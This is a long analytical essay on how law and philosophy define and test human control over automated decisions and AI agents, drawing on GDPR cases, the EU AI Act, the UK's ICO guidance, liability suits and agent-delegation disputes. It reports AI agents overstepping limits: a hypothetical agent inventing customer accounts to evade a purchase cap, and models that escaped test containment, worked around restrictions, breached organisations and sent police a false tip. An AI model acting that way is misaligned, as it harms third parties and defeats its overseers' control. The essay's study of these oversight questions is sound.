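Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Suppose the hotel company also uses an agent to sort job applications. If the agent rejects an applicant and nobody reviews the rejection, the decision is solely automated, but if a recruiter clicks "reject" under the agent's recommendation, it is no longer "solely" automated in the literal sense.

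Regulators tried to close this gap through guidance. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has quoted European guidance that a reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO also wanted companies to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had assessed its output, since their decisions might count as solely automated.

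Two Amsterdam courts disagreed about how much proof of human intervention a company must provide. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Its software flagged possible fraud, a specialist team investigated, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the district court accepted this description as evidence of "meaningful human intervention".

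In April 2023, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the drivers. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, Uber had not shown that its team in Kraków did "much more than a purely symbolic act", and it gave no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before making a final decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview first.

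The district court accepted a description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that people had used it. The appeal court's approach is better, because any company can write a procedure requiring two signatures without following it. But an interview is also fairly weak evidence, since a manager can hold one after making up their mind.

In linked judgments, the court also applied Article 22 to decisions other than dismissals. Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, had asked about its fraud probability scores, earning profiles and ride allocation, according to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers*. The court treated the scoring and the allocation as automated decisions.

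In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt, and a bank refused the applicant a loan after receiving a poor score. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that it had been unclear whether a score could count as a decision. SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. But a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the finding quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

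This reasoning suggests that an investigator can test whether human review is a formality by counting how often the final outcome differs from the software's output, whatever the staff's job titles. But the Court gave no percentage, and a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that the review is a formality. The same is true of a high approval rate for an agent's prompts.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its use of automated decisions, after complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the software automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, according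 to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. The appeal may therefore depend partly on whether Uber can produce records showing that people made those decisions.

### The British test

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

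The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but the ICO published draft guidance in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
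- take account of the relevant data and factors

An inspector can check the first four with timestamps, system permissions, staff instructions and a short examination. The last is harder to check because a reviewer can open a file without reading it. The ICO asks companies to record how the person was involved, but this record helps only if it includes the person's reasons as well as the fact that they clicked.

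The guidance excludes several kinds of control that count elsewhere. Designing the system isn't enough, because it happens long before any particular decision. Typing in the data isn't enough either. Checking an occasional decision also falls short, because the people whose cases nobody checked got no human involvement. A trading firm can comply with the law mainly by setting good limits in advance, but the hotel's recruiter has to consider each applicant. The requirements differ because trading limits protect a market from large errors, while data protection law entitles each person to human attention.

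Having a person review every decision can take a lot of time. The ICO's *Key findings* on automated recruitment give the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. If a recruiter spent three minutes on each application, the work would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. The ICO found a tension between efficiency and real human involvement, especially in rejecting candidates, and thought some employers wrongly regarded their tools as only supporting decisions. Organisations' own accounts are more favorable. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% said they did so significantly.

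Failing the British test now has milder consequences than it used to. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, replaced a general ban with a more permissive system. Unless it relies on sensitive data such as health records, a company can usually automate a significant decision if it tells the person, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. This may encourage honesty, because a company that can lawfully admit that software rejected an applicant has less reason to hire someone to click "reject".

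Two other provisions weaken the word "meaningful". With Parliament's approval, ministers may make regulations declaring that there is or isn't meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case, so they could define a token check as meaningful. The intelligence services have a separate test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never did.

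The ICO's guidance was still forthcoming in November, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that a statutory code will follow, and that courts must take it into account in relevant cases.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Data protection law concerns what a person did in a particular case, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns what a system allows people to do. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software but not an agent that buys kettles. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The article lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. An outsider could check them as follows.

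| What the person must be able to do | Possible check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Show the person cases that the system handles badly and ask what it will do | Moderate |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many the person accepts | High |
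| Interpret the output correctly | Ask what a score means and compare the answer with the technical documents | Low |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Attempt an override and see whether the outcome changes | Low |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Press the stop button halfway through a task and inspect what is left | Low |

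The requirement on automation bias is the weakest because it covers only awareness. A recruiter can know about the bias and still accept a wrong recommendation. Planting errors in the recommendations tests whether the recruiter resists the bias, which is more useful to know than whether they are aware of it, but the text doesn't require such a test.

Workplace pressure can also keep people from using an override that the software provides. If the hotel's managers question every acceptance that goes against the agent's advice, and no others, the recruiter will soon stop disagreeing with the agent. An inspector would need to look at targets, disciplinary records and the time allowed per case. Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

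Article 14 has a stricter rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate verification is important because Uber's procedure also required two people to agree, and the appeal court still found no real evidence that their agreement affected anything.

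None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. It did so partly because the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed their original 2025 deadline for the detailed technical standards. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a maker that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. The standards could determine whether "effectively" requires measured performance or only a manual, a training course and a button.

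### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account of "meaningful human control" came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase in 2013. The group argued that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about the target, doesn't meaningfully control the attack. Many governments took up the phrase in United Nations talks on such weapons.

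The United States instead requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", under a Defense Department directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. A commander could exercise that judgement by choosing when and where to switch on a missile defence system, even if nobody approved each interception. The American wording is more flexible and describes such systems more accurately, because no human could approve interceptions quickly enough. But outsiders have little basis for checking whether the level of judgement is "appropriate", and the directive's requirements for realistic testing and senior review constrain the military more than this wording does.

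In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, *tracking*, requires the whole system, including its human parts, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and its possible effects, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes tracing as a link to a human who understood the behaviour and could influence it.

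The hotel's three invented accounts fail the tracking condition because the agent responded to the request for forty kettles but not to the hotel's reasons for dealing honestly with suppliers. The tracing condition depends on whether someone, perhaps the administrator, understood that the agent could open accounts and that the hotel might have to answer for them. The night manager, who is named on a register but knows nothing about the agent, doesn't meet this condition.

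This account doesn't require anyone to operate or watch the system while it runs, so a well-designed agent left unattended overnight could be under meaningful human control. It also explains how a person operating a system can lack meaningful control over it. The main difficulty is deciding which reasons are relevant. The hotel wants cheap kettles and the shop wants to ration them, and no measurement of the agent can determine whose reasons should prevail.

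Once someone has chosen the reasons, though, tracking is fairly testable. An examiner could have the agent attempt the same purchase in two mock shops, one with a limit of ten kettles per customer and one without. The agent's behaviour tracks that reason if the limit makes it stop at ten or ask for advice, but not if it invents customers to get around the limit.

Researchers have tried to make the account more formal and measurable. Simeon Calvert, Giulio Mecacci and colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed methods for rating automated cars, which include scoring how well the people involved understand the system and their own moral responsibility. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) proposed four properties for designers to aim at, two of which are especially useful for inspectors. The situations in which the system may operate should be stated explicitly, and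 each person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The night manager would clearly fail the second requirement. These methods make assessors state their judgements openly, but two assessors could still reasonably disagree about how to score "moral awareness" from one to five.

### Do reviewers correct the software or follow it?

All of these tests assume that a competent person with enough authority will catch a fair share of the software's mistakes. The experimental evidence for this is mixed.

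*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports one of the more encouraging results. People checked, some with an AI assistant, whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which courts give to claimants when defendants don't respond. People working alone did worse than the assistant on every requirement, but people working with it did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught the majority.

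The study also measured over-reliance by counting the cases in which the assistant was wrong, people using it accepted its answer, and people without it got the answer right. Unlike a simple count of agreements, this separates the assistant's influence from errors people would have made anyway.

Judges in real cases have gained less from algorithmic recommendations. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received a risk score and a recommendation for some randomly chosen arrested people but not for others. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2025) analysed roughly 1,900 cases and found that the recommendations didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions on cash bail. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, reports that judges who received recommendations from this type of score followed them 70% of the time. Disagreeing in the other 30%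 shows independence, but not that the judges were right.

Wrong advice can greatly reduce the accuracy of trained professionals. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion the radiologists believed came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. These radiologists had the training and authority that the ICO asks for, and they were looking at the relevant data.

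Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when the people were better at the task, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. The study of default judgments is therefore an exception, perhaps because checking a file against a list of requirements depends less on vague impressions.

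In some studies, people make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Man and machine* cites a 2019 experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another experiment that year, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's.

A simple formula shows how real human involvement can make results worse. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

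*E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w*

Suppose the hotel's agent sorts 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A recruiter corrects 60% of those mistakes, leaving 20, but wrongly changes 4% of the 950 correct answers, adding 38. The company ends up with 58 mistakes instead of 50. The recruiter still passes the British test, having read the files, used independent judgement and changed the results. To count as "meaningful" under that test, a person's involvement must affect the results but need not improve them.

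The evidence is limited because most experiments are short, and people's reliance on software can change with experience. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes experimental designs that account for repeated use. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), much of the research also uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual, so it reveals little about what overseers do at work.

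### The moral crumple zone

If reviewers often can't catch mistakes, a rule requiring review may mainly determine who takes the blame. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

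One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand in confusing conditions after years of leaving most of the flying to automation. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors. The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez after the Tempe crash fits Elish's pattern fairly well, since Uber had removed other safeguards but faced no charges. The conviction of Vladimir Motin, the Solong's master, is a poor fit because he had ample time, working controls and a clear duty to keep a lookout.

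The idea is a useful warning for courts, but being the nearest human doesn't make someone innocent. A court still has to ask whether that person had the information, time and means to act. Courts consider a similar question when an executive raises the "powerless" defence under *United States v. Park*.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that they typically rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. As a result, the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Requiring the review to be "meaningful" doesn't help if nobody knows how to achieve that.

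Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the system. The public could then review that justification. This places the burden on the organisation that chose the software and can test it. The rule is demanding for a small business, but the hotel company could at least test its recruiters on a few dozen old applications before relying on their oversight.

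### Review that improves results

Defenders of human review reply that bad results often come from poorly designed review. The strongest practical evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial of roughly 106,000 women, software scored the mammograms of about half for cancer risk. One radiologist examined each low-risk case and two examined each high-risk case, with suspicious areas marked. In the other group, two radiologists examined every mammogram without AI. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work in the AI-supported group.

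The trial shows that people and software can do better together, although it didn't separately measure how often radiologists corrected the software. It also followed the principle behind the ICO's rule, since at least one person looked at every woman's images and the highest-risk cases got extra attention.

Smaller changes can help too. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's recommendation did, but people liked them less. A company that chooses its review screen based on what employees prefer may therefore end up with one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

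People also need to know what their job is. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants supervising an AI that graded students' tests mostly graded the tests again. Some later proposed focusing on unusual answers, tests with no marks or full marks, and students the AI had narrowly failed, in order to find the most errors. That is probably a better use of a teacher's time, but it can conflict with the ICO's approach, which is designed to give every person a hearing. Under that approach, students whose tests nobody checked would have had no meaningful human involvement in their grades.

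Review becomes harder to define when the software acts instead of recommending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the usual models of oversight are designed for a classifier that gives its output to a human. The hotel's recruitment agent might search for candidates, decide which records to open, discard 990 of 1,000 applications and present the last ten. A recruiter could study those ten carefully and have no involvement in the other 990 decisions. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the ICO sought evidence on AI agents until 20 November, covering logging and who counts as the "controller" under data protection law.

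Even excellent reviewers may achieve little if they check too few of an agent's choices. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated markets in which a platform and its sellers exploited weaknesses in AI shopping agents, such as a bias towards products in certain positions on the page. The simulated consumers sometimes ignored the agent and picked the best product themselves. The harm fell by 20% when they did this 20% of the time, and by 59% when they did it half the time. Real shoppers wouldn't always find the best product, so these figures are probably optimistic. Correcting the agent's bias would also protect the purchases nobody checks.

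## Control divided among developer, deployer, user and platform

The developer, deployer, user and platform each partly control an agent, so after an accident each may truthfully say that somebody else controlled part of what happened. For example, a shopper can check an agent's choices, but only the developer can correct a bias in its model.

Contracts often ignore this division of control. Olga Mack, who runs the contracts company TermScout, criticises in Above the Law clauses that make the customer "solely responsible for all outputs". An agent's outputs can include sent messages and altered records, yet the provider sets the guardrails and decides when to update the model. Mack would give a party full responsibility only for behaviour it can both control and see. Requiring control is fair between two companies negotiating a contract, but requiring visibility is riskier because a company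 could reduce its responsibility by not keeping logs. A better test would be what the company could have seen with reasonable effort.

### Who can do what with Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States in September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, in effect a separate computer, in Meta's cloud. The subscriber is both deployer and user. The table below is based on Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the fact that Meta hosts the service, and the powers any shop has over its own website.

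| Power | Person using Muse | Meta | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Sets tasks and goals | Designs Muse to continue work and make suggestions unprompted | None |
| Limit | Chooses which apps Muse can use and how, such as reading email but not sending it | Builds the Sentinel, a separate agent that must approve everything Muse sends to the internet | Sets terms of use and purchase limits |
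| Watch | Reads a list of what Muse has done and plans to do | Runs the computer that Muse works on | Sees the requests that reach its site |
| Stop | Refuses an email or purchase when Muse asks, or disconnects an app | Blocks actions through the Sentinel or suspends the service | Blocks the agent or cancels an order |
| Change | Alters Muse's access and tells it to forget things | Updates the model and the Sentinel | Changes its own pages and rules |
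| Record | Can consult the audit trail | Decides what the audit trail contains | Keeps its own orders and server logs |

Meta states that each person "stays in control of their Muse". That is a fair description of purchases, which the person can refuse one at a time, and of access to apps, but it is less accurate for everything else. The person can't change the model or the Sentinel, and learns that the Sentinel wrongly approved an action only by reading the audit trail. Meta's examples of actions that need the person's approval are sending an email and making a purchase, but Muse can also fill in forms, so it might open an account without asking.

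Meta also plans a version in which only the customer holds the key to the machine's data, so that "not even Meta can access it". Meta would then lose most of its ability to monitor Muse but could presumably still update it.

### The maker that can still send updates

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) attaches liability to this power to update. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even without proof of carelessness, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under Article 4, a product is within the "manufacturer's control" when the manufacturer supplies or modifies something in it, such as a component or an update, or agrees to somebody else doing so. It is also within the manufacturer's control when the manufacturer merely has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through a third party.

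The definition matters mainly because it restricts a defence. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. If a company releases a sound home agent in January 2027 and an update in April causes it to delete customers' family photographs, the company can't defend itself by proving that the January version worked.

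The ability to supply updates is a form of control that can be tested. An examiner can read the release history, or ask the company to send a harmless update to a test device and see whether the software changes. The test can also show that a company lacks control. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't alter the copy on a hobbyist's computer, whereas Meta can alter Muse on its own servers. The part of the definition about consent to other people's changes depends more on contracts and is harder to test.

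Like agency law, the Directive counts a power as control even if nobody has used it. This is sensible for safety defects, since otherwise a company could avoid liability by not fixing a known fault. But the Directive doesn't itself require manufacturers to provide updates, and a manufacturer isn't liable if the owner fails to install a safety update that would have prevented the harm.

Its scope is also narrow. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property used exclusively for business or data used professionally. It would therefore not cover the hotel's unwanted kettles or PocketOS's deleted database.

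EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Germany's cabinet approved an implementing bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, consumers there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. They have to rely on existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

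### Dividing fault by percentage

American juries often assign percentages of responsibility to a user and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he reached down for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

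In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla on 1 August 2025. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

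The percentages of fault can't be measurements of control. Suppose that braking would have given McGee a 95% chance of avoiding the crash, and that a version of Autopilot that refused to run on that road would have given Tesla a 90% chance of preventing it. Each would then have had nearly complete power to prevent the crash, though at different times, and the two figures add up to 185%. Shares of fault have to add up to 100%, so a jury can't base them only on what each party could have done.

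The jury also heard evidence that bears more on blame than on control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, and the advertising may have influenced how closely McGee watched the road. If Tesla had advertised the car more modestly, its share of the fault might have been smaller, but it would have had the same power to restrict Autopilot. The punitive damages, which only Tesla had to pay, were explicitly based on blame.

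The shares are therefore judgements about blame, based partly on facts about control. An investigator can test whether Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to certain roads, but not whether its share should have been 40% instead of 33%. The percentages still let a court make a manufacturer pay part of the damages without excusing a careless driver, which a rule requiring a single controller could not do.

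Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that draws on Britain's car legislation, would decide more about liability in advance. It sorts AI agents into five levels of autonomy. At Levels 1 and 2, liability stays largely with the user. It begins to move to developers and integrators at Levels 3 and 4, and they bear more of it at Level 5, where agents act with minimal human intervention. This would be more predictable than a jury, but a single level fits Muse badly. Muse works for long periods after the person has closed the app, which suggests a high level, but it asks before buying anything, which suggests a low one. A court would do better to ask who could have prevented the step that caused the harm.

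### When the developer runs the agent itself

A developer that tests its own agent is also the deployer and the user, so it has no customer to share the fault with. OpenAI and Anthropic were both in this position in 2026. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that models from both companies had escaped containment during testing, reached the open internet and breached other organisations. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's testing.

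On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, in which its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

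Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its ability to suspend access is good evidence that it could have limited the agents beforehand. It could also have watched them, but the delay in Philadelphia suggests that nobody did so in time. The company had extensive control by any definition based on what it could have done, but its control was poor if control means supervising the agent while it acts.

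The companies have mostly answered for these incidents by investigating themselves, publishing their findings and changing their practices. In each case a single company chose the model, the task and the connection to the internet, so Stan's statement that nobody could yet say who was liable is too pessimistic about identifying a defendant. It is still unsettled which law the company broke, especially if no employee intended the harm. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, the customer and the hosting company each had a reason to blame the other's settings.

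The organisations contacted had not agreed to any of this. A website can block an agent it recognises, but the police had no reason to expect a model under test to send them a tip.

### A user who permits what the platform forbids

Sometimes the user and the platform disagree about whether an agent should be on the platform. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to include a line of text in the Assistant's requests that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent.

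Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its Assistant out of Amazon's store, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the same appeals court had held that a platform could revoke another company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords with that company, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On 4 August 2026, however, the court cancelled the order against Perplexity. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever"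 as meaning a person and classed the Assistant as a tool, so in their view it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers.

The decision depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the steps. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers return navigation instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The browser on the user's computer requests the pages from Amazon.

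The digital rights group EFF welcomed the ruling as common sense, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Users do choose the errand, but they have less control over the individual steps. If a user asks for a kettle, for example, instructions from Perplexity's servers determine how the Assistant finds one. The court accepted that the Assistant relies on both the user's request and those instructions.

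The court's test is easy to check, since network records show which computer contacted Amazon. It also suits a hacking statute, which is about who entered a computer. But it is a poor general definition of control, because the legal answer might change if Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers, even though the user could type the same request and receive the same kettle.

The judges limited the ruling, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and noting that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary users criminals. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

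Amazon then relied on contract. On the evening of 20 September, it started blocking Muse after Meta refused to remove Amazon's store from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop at the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had accepted. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

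Meta may have a weaker defence under the hacking statute than Perplexity because Meta's agent, Muse, uses a browser on a machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers contact the shop. Ropes & Gray expects that such designs could lead to a different result. Yet a Muse user who approves each purchase has at least as good a claim to control the agent as someone who gives Perplexity's Assistant a task.

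### The case for a right to delegate

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) argues for a limited right to use an agent on one's own account. Customers may already search, compare and buy there, so the only question is whether they must do so by hand. The right would last until the customer withdrew it. The agent would have to act under the customer's identity and could do only what the customer's account permitted. An agent that opened accounts under invented names would fail both conditions.

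The economic argument is that people may not invest in an agent if someone else can later block it, a problem economists call "hold-up". Suppose it costs £1 million to adapt an agent to a particular shop, and the agent would then save its users £1.6 million. Once the developer has spent the money, the shop can threaten to block the agent unless it receives half the savings. The users and the developer would then share £800,000, less than the agent cost to adapt. If they foresee the threat, they won't start the project, even though its savings would have exceeded its cost by £600,000.

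Platforms reply that they bear some of the risks. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms let Perplexity collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. It also objected that hiding the agent interfered with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. Amazon's spokesperson Lara Hendrickson later compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. Perplexity answered that users' login details stay on their own devices and that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Meta likewise states that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

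Amazon's strongest argument is that agents should identify themselves, because a shop that can't distinguish them from people will struggle to trace fraud or enforce purchase limits per customer. Its complaints about the shopping experience are weaker. The letter objected that Comet didn't let customers add products to existing deliveries, but customers who mind can shop without the agent. The restaurant comparison only partly fits, because a delivery app sells a restaurant's food to the app's own customers, whereas the agent's user already has an account with Amazon. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it makes its own shopping assistants.

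Zhang and Xu accept that an unconditional right would leave agent companies with too little reason to protect platforms and third parties. They therefore propose "certified delegation", under which a platform would have to admit any agent that met set standards for authorisation, security, record-keeping and request rate, but could refuse any other. Their simulations support this arrangement but are only illustrative, and don't estimate its effects on any real platform.

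Certification is a better compromise than letting either side decide alone, because an outsider could check most of the standards. But if Amazon wrote the standards, it could recover its veto by setting conditions no competitor could meet. Certification would also leave the dispute about advertising unresolved, because an agent can be secure and honest about its identity and still skip every advertisement on the page.

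### Agents that hire other agents

Agents can also delegate tasks to other agents. Suppose the hotel's purchasing agent engages a courier company's agent to collect the kettles, and the courier's agent engages a third company's agent to book a van. Interface warns that such chains greatly increase the number of parties who might have contributed to a harm.

Under agency law, a person acting for a principal may appoint a subagent only with the principal's authority, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. A software agent can't be held responsible, so the rule has to apply to the companies behind the agents. The courier company could accept responsibility for the van booking by contract. If it hasn't, the hotel may have no agreement with the company that booked the van.

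The different kinds of control also pass down the chain unequally. The assistant manager's stop button halts the hotel's own agent, but the van booking continues unless the other companies have arranged to receive and obey a cancellation. The assistant manager also can't see the other companies' screens, so supervision is just as limited.

Instructions weaken as agents pass them on. If each handoff preserves an instruction with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that it survives *k* handoffs is

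*S = qᵏ*

If each handoff passes on an instruction 98% of the time, then in roughly one job in ten, an instruction never to use false names will not reach the last agent after five handoffs.

Limits enforced by software outside the agents last longer when work passes from one agent to another. A £500 cap on a bank card applies whichever agent uses the card, though it doesn't stop an agent from ordering on credit. Access can be limited in the same way if each agent gives the next a temporary token with narrower permissions. If an agent passes on its own token instead, the next agent can do everything the first could.

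An investigator needs to know who passed what to whom. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends an auditable chain of records from the original data to the final effect, with one entry for each handoff between agents. This is straightforward when one company runs all the agents, but if three companies each keep a log, the entries need a shared identifier and each company has to be willing to disclose its part.

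The hotel can avoid some of these problems by forbidding its agent to hire others, or by requiring approval for each hire. The program around the hotel's model can enforce either rule when its agent hires the courier, but not when the courier's agent books the van, because that booking is made on somebody else's computer.

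## Which definitions of control can be tested

When several companies contribute to an agent's work, each tends to describe its own part in whatever way suits it. An outsider can choose between their accounts only if control is defined so that facts can contradict a claim about who had it.

### What a testable definition needs

Suppose the hotel company's policy states that "the night manager is in control of purchasing at all times". Nothing that happens to a purchase could prove this wrong. An examiner could replace it with the testable claim that whoever is on the night desk can cancel any order above £100 within ten minutes of the agent placing it, in at least 95 of 100 attempts.

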